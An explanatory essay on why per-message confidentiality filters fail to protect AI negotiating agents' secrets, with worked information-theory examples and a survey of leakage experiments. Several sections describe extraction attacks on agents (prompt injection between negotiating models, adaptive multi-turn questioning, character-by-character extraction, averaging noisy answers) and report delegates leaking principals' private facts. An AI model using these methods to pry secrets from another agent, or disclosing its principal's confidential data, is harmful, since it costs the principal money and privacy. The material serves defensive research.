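# Why checking each message alone fails to protect an AI negotiator's secrets, and what tracking disclosures requires

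## What does a confidentiality check on a negotiating agent do?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading documents, calling other software and writing messages. Some agents now negotiate for people, for example by haggling over a second-hand bicycle, disputing a phone bill or asking a landlord to return a deposit. To do so, they hold private facts about the person they act for. A confidentiality check is separate software that reads what the agent is about to send and decides whether the other side may see it.

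### The parties and their secrets

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses the sale of a used car as an example. The owner asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and she is eager to sell. She briefs an AI agent to find a buyer without revealing her minimum or her eagerness. She is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent negotiates, and the agent is her delegate. The buyer, or the buyer's own AI agent, is the counterpart. The $12,000 is her reservation price, the worst price she would accept, and anything she gets above it is her surplus, so a sale at $13,500 gives her a surplus of $1,500. The counterpart never sees the briefing but can ask questions, apply pressure, flatter the agent or falsely claim to have another car to view that afternoon.

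Arrangements like this already exist. Li and Shi mention Pine AI, a service that negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone for its users. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace in which the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about their asking prices and what they would pay for other items. The answers shaped the agents' instructions, and the agents then closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without consulting the employees again. One buyer's agent began its search for a bicycle by announcing that it had up to $100 to spend. Every participant had the same $100 budget, so the figure was perhaps not very secret, and the agent still got a folding bike for $65. In a less friendly market, a principal would want a check to stop a message like that.

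Some counterparts will look for such lines. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, according to *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relayed reporting from the Financial Times. In one negotiation, an agent tried to get private information from its opponent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message for the other model to obey.

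*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), a benchmark of agents that negotiate refunds, bills and sales, separates three kinds of secret: the principal's limit, strategic weaknesses and sensitive facts. The limit is the reservation price, and a counterpart who learns it can offer exactly that and wait, which may let them take the whole surplus. Strategic weaknesses include a deadline, eagerness and the lack of any alternative, and each gives the counterpart a reason to concede less. Sensitive facts, such as a diagnosis, an account balance or a licence number, may have no bearing on the price but still do harm if disclosed. Li and Shi add the secrets of third parties, such as the names of other witnesses to an incident. They also point out that a delegate can reveal a fact without stating it, as when it shows the seller's eagerness by calling her "pretty motivated".

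A delegate that said nothing would protect all of this, but it could not sell a car. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent booking a medical appointment. The clinic needs to know the type of appointment, the times that suit the patient and the medically relevant background, but not the full medical history or the insurance identifiers. The benchmark therefore scores an agent both on the protected facts it withholds and on the useful facts it shares. In Liu's refund disputes, the company's best possible offer goes up when the delegate produces the right evidence, such as a receipt dated within the return period. Li and Shi count a delegate as failing if it declines to summarise the owner's notes for the owner herself.

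Keeping the delegate ignorant does not help much either. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later trial in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, each agent knew its principal's tastes only from a short chat. Its ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the trading itself went well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents did not know enough about their principals. A useful delegate therefore has to know things that it must not repeat, and the usual remedy is a filter between the delegate and the counterpart.

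### How the check handles one reply

The common design checks one message at a time. The delegate drafts a reply, and the filter inspects it and either passes it unchanged, removes part of it, or blocks it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes this sequence for a commercial filtering service from Amazon's cloud division. The service first screens the incoming message. If the message passes, the model writes a response, and the service checks it against the rules the developer has configured. If the response breaks no rule, the service returns it to the application unchanged. Otherwise, it masks the sensitive part or replaces the whole response with a preset blocking message.

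The check can be a pattern matcher that searches the draft for strings of a known shape, such as a run of 10 to 12 digits that could be a bank account number, or for particular values that the developer has listed. It can also be a second model that reads the draft for meaning. Products often combine these methods, and *guardscope* (2026) lists several such toolkits, including NeMo Guardrails, in which developers write a sequence of checks around the model, and Llama Guard, a model that only does screening.

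*Judging Before Propagation* (2026) describes a gate that uses the combination on messages between AI agents. The gate splits a draft into sentence-like claims and compares each claim with each protected fact, which it has rewritten as a short proposition. For the car, the proposition might be "Information about the seller's minimum price: $12,000". If the protected value appears word for word in a claim, the gate flags the claim. For the other pairs, a small model scores the similarity of the two texts, with a maximum of 1. The gate drops pairs that score below 0.35, and another model tests whether the claims in the remaining pairs imply the protected fact. The gate then cuts the flagged text and checks the rest. If nothing safe remains, it blocks the whole message.

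Many filters return a score rather than a decision. The service described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* returns a score between 0 and 1 for each type of problem and takes no action. The developer sets the threshold and decides whether crossing it will block the draft, redact a phrase, make the delegate try again, or refer the matter to a person.

Checking each message is good at catching a secret that one message states outright. Li and Shi attach a list of aliases to every private fact, so that "12k" can count as much as "$12,000". Liu's rule for a disclosed limit looks for the reservation price in the same sentence as language about limits or authority, as in "the lowest we can accept is $425". It ignores a bare proposal of $425, since a negotiator has to be able to name a figure. Li and Shi, like Liu, use their rules to score transcripts, but a developer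 could run the same rules on drafts. Account numbers are even easier to catch. The filter in AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* covers bank account, payment card, passport and tax numbers (PII stands for personally identifiable information), and it recognises a card number even from its last four digits. The filter in OpenAI's *Contains PII* can also find an email address disguised in Base64, an encoding that turns text into seemingly random letters and digits.

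What a confidentiality check covers depends on where the developer installs it. AWS warns that its PII filter does not evaluate text that the model writes into a tool call (an instruction to other software). A negotiating agent that sends its offers by calling an email program could therefore send an account number without the filter checking it, unless the developer checks the tool call separately.

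### Stateless and stateful filters

Filters also differ in what they may take into account, and much of what follows in later sections turns on this. A stateless filter computes its decision from the current exchange alone:

decision = *f*(latest question, draft reply, secret, rules)

A stateful filter has one more input:

decision = *f*(latest question, draft reply, secret, rules, earlier conversation)

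To tell a stateless filter from a stateful one, one can keep the draft and the question it answers, and replace the earlier conversation with a different one. A stateless filter will always treat the draft the same way, but a stateful one may not. From here on, "per-message check" means a stateless filter. A disclosure tracker is a stateful filter whose decision depends on what this counterpart has already been told.

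Giving a filter the conversation history makes no difference unless the filter uses it. A bug report for the website software Drupal, *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, describes two filters for incoming messages that receive the full chat history but inspect only its last entry, which makes them stateless. The filter in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* reads up to ten turns by default, so by turn eleven it no longer reads turn one. Setting the limit to one makes it a single-turn check. Although this filter can use earlier turns, it looks for attempts to manipulate the model and does not add up what the model has disclosed.

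*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, compares the two designs. Its "myopic" monitor and its "guardian" both produce a suspicion score and apply the threshold the same way, but the guardian also receives a log of every message the monitored agent has produced. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, distinguish more designs. To decide whether to answer a question, the agents in their experiments use their own data, that data plus a list of sensitive items, or both plus the past questions. The most elaborate version adds an estimate of what the questioner already knows.

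The delegate's memory is separate from the filter's. Nearly every delegate remembers the conversation, because a language model in a chat rereads the earlier messages each time it writes. In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) model each of their agent's responses as depending on the whole interaction so far, and observe that filters that work on the text of single prompts don't take the rest of the conversation into account. So a delegate may be rereading the $11,000 offer it turned down an hour ago while its filter processes the next draft as though the conversation had just begun. The delegate's memory helps it bargain consistently, but the filter can't use the earlier messages unless someone has built it to read them.

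### Belief, leakage and error

How much a reply gives away depends on what the counterpart believed before it. Suppose the car buyer thinks the seller's minimum is one of eight figures, from $10,500 to $14,000 in steps of $500, and has no reason to favour any of them. The buyer's prior, the probability the buyer gives each possible secret before the reply, is then 1/8 for each figure. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment on bargaining between language models, an agent's instructions can include a similar prior, in which the opponent's reservation price is equally likely to fall anywhere between a low figure and a high one.

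Now the buyer asks whether the seller would take anything under $12,500, and the delegate truthfully answers yes. Four possible figures remain, from $10,500 to $12,000. The posterior, the probability after the reply, is 1/4 for each of these and zero for the rest.

The buyer has gained one bit, which is what a yes/no answer gives when both answers are equally likely. Here it cut the possible minimums from eight to four. In general, the leakage about the true secret is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its posterior probability to its prior probability, and log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/8) is 1. Identifying one figure out of eight takes three bits. When one answer is likelier than the other, a question yields less on average, though the rarer answer yields more. If the buyer had first asked whether the minimum was exactly $12,000, a yes would have given all three bits, and a no only about 0.19.

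The same words can leak different amounts to different listeners. If a buyer has already heard from the seller's neighbour that the seller would go below $12,500, the buyer learns nothing from the delegate's yes. Patil and colleagues therefore describe the questioner's knowledge as coming from both the background information it started with and the replies it has collected since.

A filter can also block a harmless reply, which is called a false positive. If it blocks 2 out of every 100 harmless replies, its false positive rate is 2%. Over a negotiation with ten harmless replies, the chance that it blocks at least one is about 18%, assuming errors are independent. Published rates may count something other than replies. Das and Fioretto, for example, count the harmless conversations that their filter flags, so their rate is not comparable with a rate per reply.

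Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more real violations through. For its jailbreak filter, OpenAI suggests starting at a confidence of 0.7, raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 for fewer false positives, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. How severe the tradeoff is depends on the model that does the scoring. OpenAI tested the filter on a sample of 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks, and measured how many attacks it caught when it could wrongly flag only 1% of the harmless conversations. It caught practically all of them with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, but none with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which is the default. These results are for manipulation attempts and may not carry over to secrets, but the same tradeoff applies to any filter that compares a score with a threshold.

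## Why can every reply pass while the secret gets out?

Most guardrails for language models evaluate each prompt and response in isolation, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026). But a counterpart can keep every reply and may infer far more from all of them together than from any one alone.

### Sixteen prices and four replies

Suppose a seller lists a used laptop and tells her delegate that she would accept as little as $540. After looking at similar sales, the buyer thinks her minimum is one of 16 equally likely prices, from $400 to $700 in steps of $20. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information.

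Before offering anything, the buyer asks whether the seller would hypothetically consider something under $560. The delegate truthfully replies that she would. The buyer then asks about offers under $480, $520 and $540, and the delegate answers no each time.

| What the reply shows | Prices left, judged alone | Leakage alone (bits) | Prices left, with earlier replies | Leakage given earlier replies (bits) |
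|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum is below $560 | 8 | 1.00 | 8 | 1 |
| Minimum is at least $480 | 12 | 0.42 | 4 | 1 |
| Minimum is at least $520 | 10 | 0.68 | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum is at least $540 | 9 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

A per-message check starts from the full list of 16 prices for every draft. If it blocks any reply that leaves fewer than six candidates, it releases all four replies, because each leaves at least eight. The gate in *Judging Before Propagation*, which tests whether a claim implies the protected fact, would release them too. For example, the claim that the seller won't go below $520 does not imply that her minimum is $540.

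The buyer, meanwhile, uses each reply to rule out half of the remaining prices. After the fourth reply, only $540 is left.

Adding up the separate scores would have given an inaccurate warning. The total is 2.92 bits, which would suggest that about two prices were still possible.

### Replies that leak nothing alone

Each reply about the laptop leaks something that a sufficiently sensitive filter might catch. But some secrets can get out through replies that individually leak nothing, and checking each reply alone would miss them.

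Suppose the secret is whether the seller has to sell this week or next. Her brother is selling a motorbike, and he also has until either this week or next. The two deadlines are unrelated, and the buyer thinks each is equally likely to be either week. In one reply, the delegate mentions that the brother has until next week. In another, it mentions that the siblings have different deadlines. Either reply alone leaves the seller's two possible deadlines equally likely, but together they reveal that she has to sell this week.

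The operation here is exclusive-or, which takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If a secret bit is the exclusive-or of two fair, independent bits, knowing one of them leaves the odds on the secret at 50:50, but knowing both reveals it. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, use a system that outputs a random bit, then the exclusive-or of that bit and the secret. Each output alone leaks 0 bits, but the two together leak 1. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats exclusive-or as the standard example of synergy, which is information that a set of facts provides together but no single fact provides alone. The one-time pad in cryptography also relies on exclusive-or, and neither its key nor the encrypted message is useful without the other.

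A secret can be split into more than two pieces. If it is split into eleven, any ten reveal nothing about it, but all eleven together reveal it. A filter that rereads only the last ten turns would therefore miss the leak, just as one that rereads none would.

The example of the brother's motorbike is contrived, and real facts are rarely this neatly balanced. It proves that a secret can get out even when every reply passes, but not how often this happens. In the tests in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), most disclosures came early in the conversation, with no sign of sustained accumulation.

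### The chain rule

The general result behind both examples is an identity from information theory:

I(S; M₁, …, M_T) = I(S; M₁) + I(S; M₂ | M₁) + … + I(S; M_T | M₁, …, M_{T−1})

S is the secret, M₁ is the first reply, and T is the number of replies. I(S; M₁) is the mutual information between the secret and the first reply, which is the leakage in bits averaged over all possible secrets and replies, weighted by their probabilities. The vertical bar means "given", so I(S; M₂ | M₁) is what the second reply adds, on average, for someone who already has the first. The left-hand side is the leakage of the whole conversation.

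The proof takes a few lines. Write H(S) for the entropy of the secret, the average number of bits the counterpart still lacks, which is 4 for the laptop before any reply. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) defines mutual information "given" something as the drop in entropy that the new observation causes. For two replies,

I(S; M₁, M₂) = H(S) − H(S | M₁, M₂)

= [H(S) − H(S | M₁)] + [H(S | M₁) − H(S | M₁, M₂)]

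= I(S; M₁) + I(S; M₂ | M₁)

The middle line subtracts H(S | M₁) and adds it back. Each further reply adds a term to the sum in the same way. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) uses this identity, which it summarizes as "Rounds add", to account for leakage over repeated rounds.

The total leakage, however, is the sum of each reply's leakage *given the earlier ones*. A per-message check doesn't use the earlier replies, so for the second reply it can calculate at best I(S; M₂), not I(S; M₂ | M₁). For the brother and sister, I(S; M₁) and I(S; M₂) are both 0, while I(S; M₂ | M₁) is 1. A longer secret can leak in the same way. If we write the laptop's minimum as four binary digits and split each digit in two by exclusive-or, eight replies that each leak 0 bits will together disclose all 4. So whatever limit a developer sets on a single reply's leakage, even zero, the counterpart can learn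 the whole secret from replies that all stay within it. The only limit on the total is H(S), the size of the secret.

A per-message check can also overstate how much a reply discloses. A buyer who has already heard that the minimum is at least $520 learns nothing from hearing that it is at least $480, but the check would still count 0.42 bits as disclosed.

There is a condition under which the separate scores do limit the total. Kawamoto and colleagues prove that if the replies are independent of one another once the secret is fixed, the total is at most the sum of the separate leakages. For two replies, the gap between the total and that sum is

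I(M₁; M₂ | S) − I(M₁; M₂)

The first term measures how well one reply predicts the other for someone who knows the secret, and the second measures the same for someone who doesn't. Anyone who knows the sister's deadline can work out one reply from the other, so the first term is 1 bit. Without the deadline, one reply doesn't help predict the other, so the second term is 0 and the total exceeds the sum by 1 bit. If the buyer had fixed the four laptop questions in advance, the secret alone would determine every answer, so the first term would be 0 and the total could not exceed the sum.

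Yet the separate scores for the laptop came to 2.92 bits, and the buyer gained 4 bits. This can happen because the theorem is about averages. Averaged over all 16 possible minimums, the separate leakages of these four questions sum to 3.75 bits, while the total leakage is only 1.88 bits. Half of the possible sellers, those with a minimum of $560 or more, would have answered no four times and left the buyer with eight possible prices. The seller with a minimum of $540 reveals more than average, so a guarantee about the average seller doesn't protect her.

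Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study chains of agents in which each agent passes its output to the next. They show that if each of N agents' outputs leaks at most ε bits about that agent's own secret, the final output leaks at most (2^N − 1)ε bits about all the secrets. For three agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each, that bound is 0.7 bits rather than 0.3. They conclude that limits on individual agents cannot guarantee the privacy of the whole system, and their experiments show leakage growing with the length of the chain. But an upper bound doesn't show that any system leaks that much, and their observer sees only the last output, whereas a buyer reads every reply. The exclusive-or example is a stronger and much simpler proof that separate limits can fail in a conversation.

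### Three ways replies combine

Replies can together narrow the range of possible values for a secret, as they did for the laptop. They can also give the counterpart facts that can be linked through a shared key, or several noisy versions of the same answer to average.

Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) formally model narrowing in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*. In their model, the system that answers questions keeps no state. The questioner knows the prior and how the system responds to each question. It chooses each question based on the answers so far and updates its beliefs after every answer.

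A buyer who adapts like this needs four questions whatever the minimum is, while one who has to write the list in advance needs 15 to be sure of finding it, one for each boundary between neighbouring prices. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that in general a fixed list can extract as much information as an adaptive strategy, and that it needs to be at most n times as long, where n is the number of different questions available. So a filter that only looks for suspiciously clever follow-up questions would not be enough, because a fixed list can extract the same secret.

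An attacker can also narrow down secrets that aren't quantities. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) consider an attacker who extracts a password or access key one character per turn. If the secret is a ten-digit account number, a reply that gives one digit leaves a billion possibilities, and a pattern matcher that searches each reply for a run of ten digits never finds one. Their ideal monitor would score each reply given the earlier ones and cap the chain-rule sum of those scores. In a small synthetic test, their approximation of it caught attacks that per-turn detectors missed.

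Joining facts requires a key, which shows that they are about the same person or thing. In an example from Patil and colleagues, one agent holds a table that matches customer numbers to names, another holds purchases of medical products, and a third holds insurance claims. The list of names contains no health information, and the purchase records don't show which purchases were made by a customer named John. But someone who gets answers from all three agents can use the customer number to link the tables. They can then see that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit and has no diagnosed heart condition, and infer something that none of the tables states, that he is probably worried about his heart.

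Within one conversation, messages may be linked simply because they are all about the same person. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) describes someone who chats with a banking assistant and gives their name in turn 2, their city in turn 4, their employer in turn 5 and their income in turn 7. Together these details may well identify one individual. Panjwani says no single message would trigger a conventional masking tool, but that depends on the settings, since these tools can replace names with placeholders. Here the user discloses the details, and the risk comes from anyone who can read the model provider's logs. The same thing could happen with a delegate, which often has to give a name and a place to meet.

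The counterpart may also get one of the facts from outside the conversation. If the delegate gives a collection address, and a public listing shows that the flat there changes hands on the 30th, the buyer has a good idea of the seller's deadline.

If a filter blurs a secret instead of blocking it, a buyer can recover the secret by averaging many answers. Suppose the laptop seller's delegate answers each question about her minimum by adding a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of $40. A buyer who rounds one answer to the nearest of the 16 prices will get the true minimum, $540, about 20% of the time. If the delegate draws a fresh error for each answer, the errors tend to cancel. The average of 16 answers gives the right price about 68% of the time, and the average of 64 about 95%.

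*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack on existing tools that add noise to private values. The tools add fresh noise to each answer, so over *q* requests the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*q*. An attacker can ask for the value itself and then for other figures calculated from it. For the laptop, the attacker could ask for the minimum in dollars, then as a percentage of the asking price, then as the largest possible discount. Two buyers who share their answers can do the same with one question each. Anshumaan and colleagues propose drawing the noise once and reusing it.

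In the long run, averaging recovers everything the answers can distinguish. Wu, Issa and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, show that when someone observes a secret repeatedly through independent noise of a known kind, the leakage approaches the whole secret exponentially fast. The speed depends on the two possible secrets that are hardest to tell apart, which for the laptop would be neighbouring prices. They warn that their bounds are often loose for moderate numbers of observations, so the theorem gives little idea of how much a ten-turn negotiation would leak.

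Averaging can also get past a filter that checks whether a reply helps the counterpart guess the secret. Kawamoto and colleagues give a numerical example that fits a common bargaining question, whether a rival buyer exists. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance of a rival, and each of the delegate's answers has a 90% chance of being truthful. If the delegate says once that there is a rival, the odds become 50:50, so the buyer still can't do better than guessing that there is none. With no answers or one, the buyer's best guess is right 90% of the time on average. With two, it is right 97.2% of the time. By this measure, each answer alone leaks nothing but the two together do leak information, even though they are independent once the truth is fixed.

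### What a stricter filter would have to refuse

A stricter filter can still leak the secret. If the laptop filter allows at most half a bit per reply, it blocks the statement that the minimum is at least $520, along with any other reply that leaves fewer than 12 prices. But the buyer can ask whether the minimum is exactly $400, then exactly $420, and so on. Each "no" leaves 15 prices when judged alone, a leakage of 0.09 bits, and seven of them together rule out every price up to $520. At $540 the truthful answer is yes, which the filter blocks, and the buyer can infer from the block that the minimum is $540.

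To prevent this, the ceiling has to be below 0.09 bits, which blocks any reply that rules out even one price. The delegate then couldn't reject an offer of $400, because a rejection would rule out $400 as the seller's minimum, or at least make it less likely. It also couldn't accept $580, because that would show that the minimum is $580 or less, leaving only ten possible prices. A filter this strict would protect the minimum but prevent the sale.

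In the brother and sister's case, no ceiling helps because both replies already score zero. The developer would need a rule about content, such as never mentioning the brother's deadline. That rule would work, but it would also block safe replies, since either reply is safe if the delegate never sends the other. If a stateless filter would release each reply on its own, it will release both. To protect the secret, the filter must always refuse one of them, even in the many conversations where the other never comes up, and each of those refusals is a false positive. A disclosure tracker could release whichever reply came up first and refuse only the other.

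A rule of this kind also depends on the developer foreseeing the combination. If a delegate knows 20 facts about its principal, the developer has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to consider, plus any combinations with facts the counterpart might already know.

### When checking each reply is enough

If the delegate sends a counterpart only one message, as in a sealed bid, the chain rule has a single term and a per-message check can in principle calculate it. This assumes the bidders don't pool what they receive.

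A per-message check can also be enough for a secret that plays no part in the negotiation. A delegate selling a laptop doesn't need the seller's passport number to decide what to say, so its ordinary replies leak nothing about the number, even taken together. Only a reply that contains some or all of the number can leak anything. The check can block every such reply, even one that reveals a single digit, with almost no harm to the negotiation, because an honest buyer has no reason to ask for any part of the number.

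The third case is a short conversation with small leaks. If the replies are independent once the secret is fixed, ten replies that each leak at most 0.1 bits on average disclose at most 1 bit on average, out of the laptop's 4 bits. But something has to enforce the limit of ten replies, and a counter that does so is already a simple kind of memory.

Ordinary haggling fits none of these cases well, because it usually takes several turns and the delegate has to consult the reservation price on almost every offer to decide whether to accept, refuse or counter.

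## How often do language models lose secrets this way?

A counterpart can work out a secret from replies that each pass a filter, but experiments differ widely on how often this happens with language models. In one experiment, a persistent questioner extracted a secret in 75% of conversations. In another, researchers compared more than 170,000 pairs of agents' records and found none that revealed a secret only when combined. Most of the leaks in these experiments were outright statements, which a per-message check could catch. But several of the experiments counted only outright statements, so they are weak evidence about leaks that build up gradually.

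### A questioner who keeps trying

In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) ran an audit called Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage (CMPL). In one scenario, a hospital's delegate answers an insurer's questions so that the insurer can approve a claim. The delegate has the patient's record, and each item is labeled to show whether the delegate may share it.

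The counterpart is a second language model that tries to learn one forbidden item, such as the family's medical history. On each turn, it reviews the conversation, revises its plan and writes a polite message that fits the supposed purpose of the call. After every turn, a third model, the auditor, compares the conversation with the true secret. If the delegate has stated the secret, the auditor records an explicit leak. In some runs, the counterpart also guesses the secret 20 times from slightly altered copies of the conversation. If enough guesses agree and are right, the auditor records an inferred leak.

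The delegate ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model from 2024. Each test covered 20 people and allowed up to 100 turns. A counterpart that planned only its next move got the delegate to state the family history in 15 of the 20 conversations (75%). A counterpart that followed a longer plan succeeded in 13. With so few conversations, the 75% rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%.

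An older attack, which asks single questions without building on the answers, succeeded for only 15% of the patients, although it had as many attempts as the others had turns. In a second scenario, where the delegate arranges a job interview and must not reveal what else is in the candidate's calendar, the older attack extracted no secrets. The adaptive counterparts learned about confidential meetings in 35% and 45% of conversations, and about other job interviews in 55%. When the counterpart asked only for what the task required, the delegate usually finished within five turns and leaked nothing.

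The counterpart with the longer plan also succeeded more often when it ran on a larger model. With the delegate unchanged, its success rate rose from 55% of conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model to 90% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

All of these successes were explicit leaks. In one, the counterpart asked about lifestyle and family, and the delegate replied that the record showed no family history of coronary artery disease. The counterpart then cited new genetic testing guidelines and asked about hereditary markers. The delegate answered that the record included an early, fatal heart attack on the mother's side. The earlier questions may have helped draw out the secret, but the last reply contained all of it. A per-message check with the family history on its list could have blocked that reply.

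Das and colleagues tested inferred leaks separately, with mental health conditions as the secret. The counterpart guessed the condition confidently and correctly for 70% of patients with the longer plan and 60% without it. But these rates include conditions that the delegate named outright, so they don't show how often the counterpart had to infer the condition. In one case the delegate mentioned that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the counterpart correctly inferred depression. A filter that knew what the drug treats could have caught this clue without any memory. The counterpart also guessed wrong for every patient who had no mental health condition, because it took general talk about anxiety or depression as a hint.

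When leaks occurred depended on the counterpart's approach. Das and colleagues estimated the chance of a leak per turn, averaged over the conversation so far. For confidential meetings, this average peaked at around 10 to 20 turns when the counterpart used the longer plan, but was highest at the start when the counterpart planned one move at a time.

### An observer who adds up searches

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests for accumulation more directly. Its agents answer chains of questions by searching a company's private documents and the public web. An observer, such as the operator of the search service, sees the web searches in order but not the documents or the answers. In one example, an agent searches the web twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a company, Lee's Market, then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document. The next question depends on that figure,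 so the third web search, on a different subject, includes 15%. No single search reveals that Lee's traffic grew by 15%, but the observer can infer it from all three.

Gurung and colleagues built 1,001 such tasks and had a language model play the observer. Across six open-weight models, the rate at which the observer recovered at least part of a private fact ranged from 9.7% of tasks with Gemma4-31B to 42.9% with GPT-OSS-20B.

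The study's design raises these rates in two ways. When a question linked one document to the next, Gurung and colleagues kept it only if a model's trial searches contained the linking detail, which selected for tasks likely to produce leaks. They also counted partial matches. The overall rate for Qwen3-4B was 34.0%, but the observer produced a complete private fact without prompting in only 11.7% of tasks. The measured rate also depends on which model judges the leaks. On the same 100 tasks, StepFun-3.5-Flash found leaks in 38.3% and Opus 4.7 in 52.0%.

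They then tried filters that edit each search on its own. One removes the company's name and any other named entity the agent has already seen in the private documents. It cut Qwen3-4B's leaks from 34.0% to 11.6%, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. A stricter filter, which removes every named entity, cut leaks to 3.8% but lowered the share of completed tasks from 48.7% to 42.5%.

Fewer than two-thirds of the leaks may have come from single searches, because a filter that strips the company's name from each search can also prevent some combinations. The name often links one fact to another in these tasks, so removing it can keep the facts apart without a record of earlier searches.

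Gurung and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to leak less, rewarding it for finding the right documents and penalising it for leaks. The model leaked in 15.1% of tasks when they penalised only what each batch of searches gave away on its own, and in 14.5% when they penalised only what a batch added in combination with earlier ones. Penalising both brought the rate down to 6.5%. So both kinds of leak seem to occur, and training against one leaves much of the other. The comparison is rough because each version comes from a single training run and one batch can contain several searches.

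### Conversations that leak early

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* provides the main evidence against slow accumulation. Its agents, running on Qwen3-32B, worked through 485 corporate, financial, medical and legal scenarios of up to 20 scripted turns each. The researchers ran each scenario twice with different secrets and recorded when a protected value first appeared in the agents' messages, logs or other output.

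| Turns | First disclosures | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 3.8 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 6.9 |

Of the 311 first disclosures, 60% came in turns 2 and 3. Another 22% came after turn 10, when the rate per turn was higher than in turns 6 to 10.

The script may explain part of this timing. Agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of turns that requested confirmation, and in less than 3% of each of the script's seven other kinds of turn. If the first confirmation request tended to come in turn 2 or 3, disclosures would cluster there regardless of the model.

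The researchers also looked for secrets that are revealed only when two sources are combined. A judge model compared 3,195 pairs of channels, such as an agent's messages and its logs, and 172,949 pairs of agents' views. It flagged 528 pairs in which neither half seemed to reveal the secret but both together did. The researchers checked and rejected all of them. Most of the flagged pairs of agents' views contained no evidence of the true value, and in the remaining 60, one agent already had it word for word.

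This is good evidence that agents doing ordinary teamwork seldom reveal secrets through a combination of remarks. A negotiation is a harder test because a buyer can ask for the missing piece, whereas the observer in these scenarios only listened. Many of the secrets were items such as account numbers and dates of birth, which an observer can rarely infer from other remarks about the work. Patil and colleagues, by contrast, built their scenarios so that the facts would combine. Comparing pairs would also miss any secret that takes three pieces to reveal.

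*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) compared one-turn and six-turn conversations between two agents. One agent, which holds an average of 147 facts about its principal, contacts the other for a purpose such as negotiating with a landlord. A fact counts as leaked if the agent states all of it and sharing it is inappropriate for that purpose.

The effect of conversation length varied by model. Without privacy instructions, six-turn conversations leaked 3.1 times as much as single-turn ones with Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.4 times as much with Llama 3.1 8B, but about the same amount with Qwen3-8B. If every turn leaked the same number of new facts, six turns would leak six times as much as one, well above even the largest of these increases. Within the six-turn conversations, almost every model leaked most in the first or second turn. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the share of inappropriate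 facts leaked per turn fell from about 4.6% in turn 2 to about 1.3% in turn 6. Longer conversations can therefore leak more in total, but Sharma and colleagues counted complete statements and didn't measure hints adding up.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to bargaining. Three to seven agents negotiate for up to ten rounds over matters such as a renewable energy project, and their private facts affect what they can accept. GPT-5 then reads the whole transcript and judges whether each private fact can be inferred from it. Hints count as partial leaks. For example, if a chairman secretly expects a donation in return for backing a solar project, it would be a partial leak to say that the project's success "would really help my financial and career trajectory".

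Even when their instructions listed what to keep secret and set a penalty for disclosing it, GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of the private facts and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7%. About four-fifths of each model's leaks were partial. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 often leaked a substantial part of their secrets by the second or third round, while GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick tended to leak later. The judge reads the whole transcript, so its count can include facts revealed only by several messages together, but Juneja and colleagues don't report how many leaks were of this kind.

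A model that has kept a secret for the first few turns can still reveal it later. *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) used 1,000 dialogues in which a user mentions a phone number, email address, Social Security number or credit card number during a task. After up to six exchanges on other subjects, the model was asked for the secret with three different prompts, each tried separately. At least one of them retrieved it in 38.7% of dialogues with DeepSeek-R1, 47.7% with GPT-OSS-120B and 54.6% with Qwen3-VL-235B. The number of exchanges in between made little difference.

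These rates probably overstate the risk for a delegate, since the user had not shared the detail in confidence, and a model that repeats a user's own phone number on request may be doing nothing wrong. The experiment measures how long a secret stays retrievable and doesn't test whether separate disclosures add up to reveal one. The results imply that a filter has to keep checking for the earliest secrets until the conversation ends.

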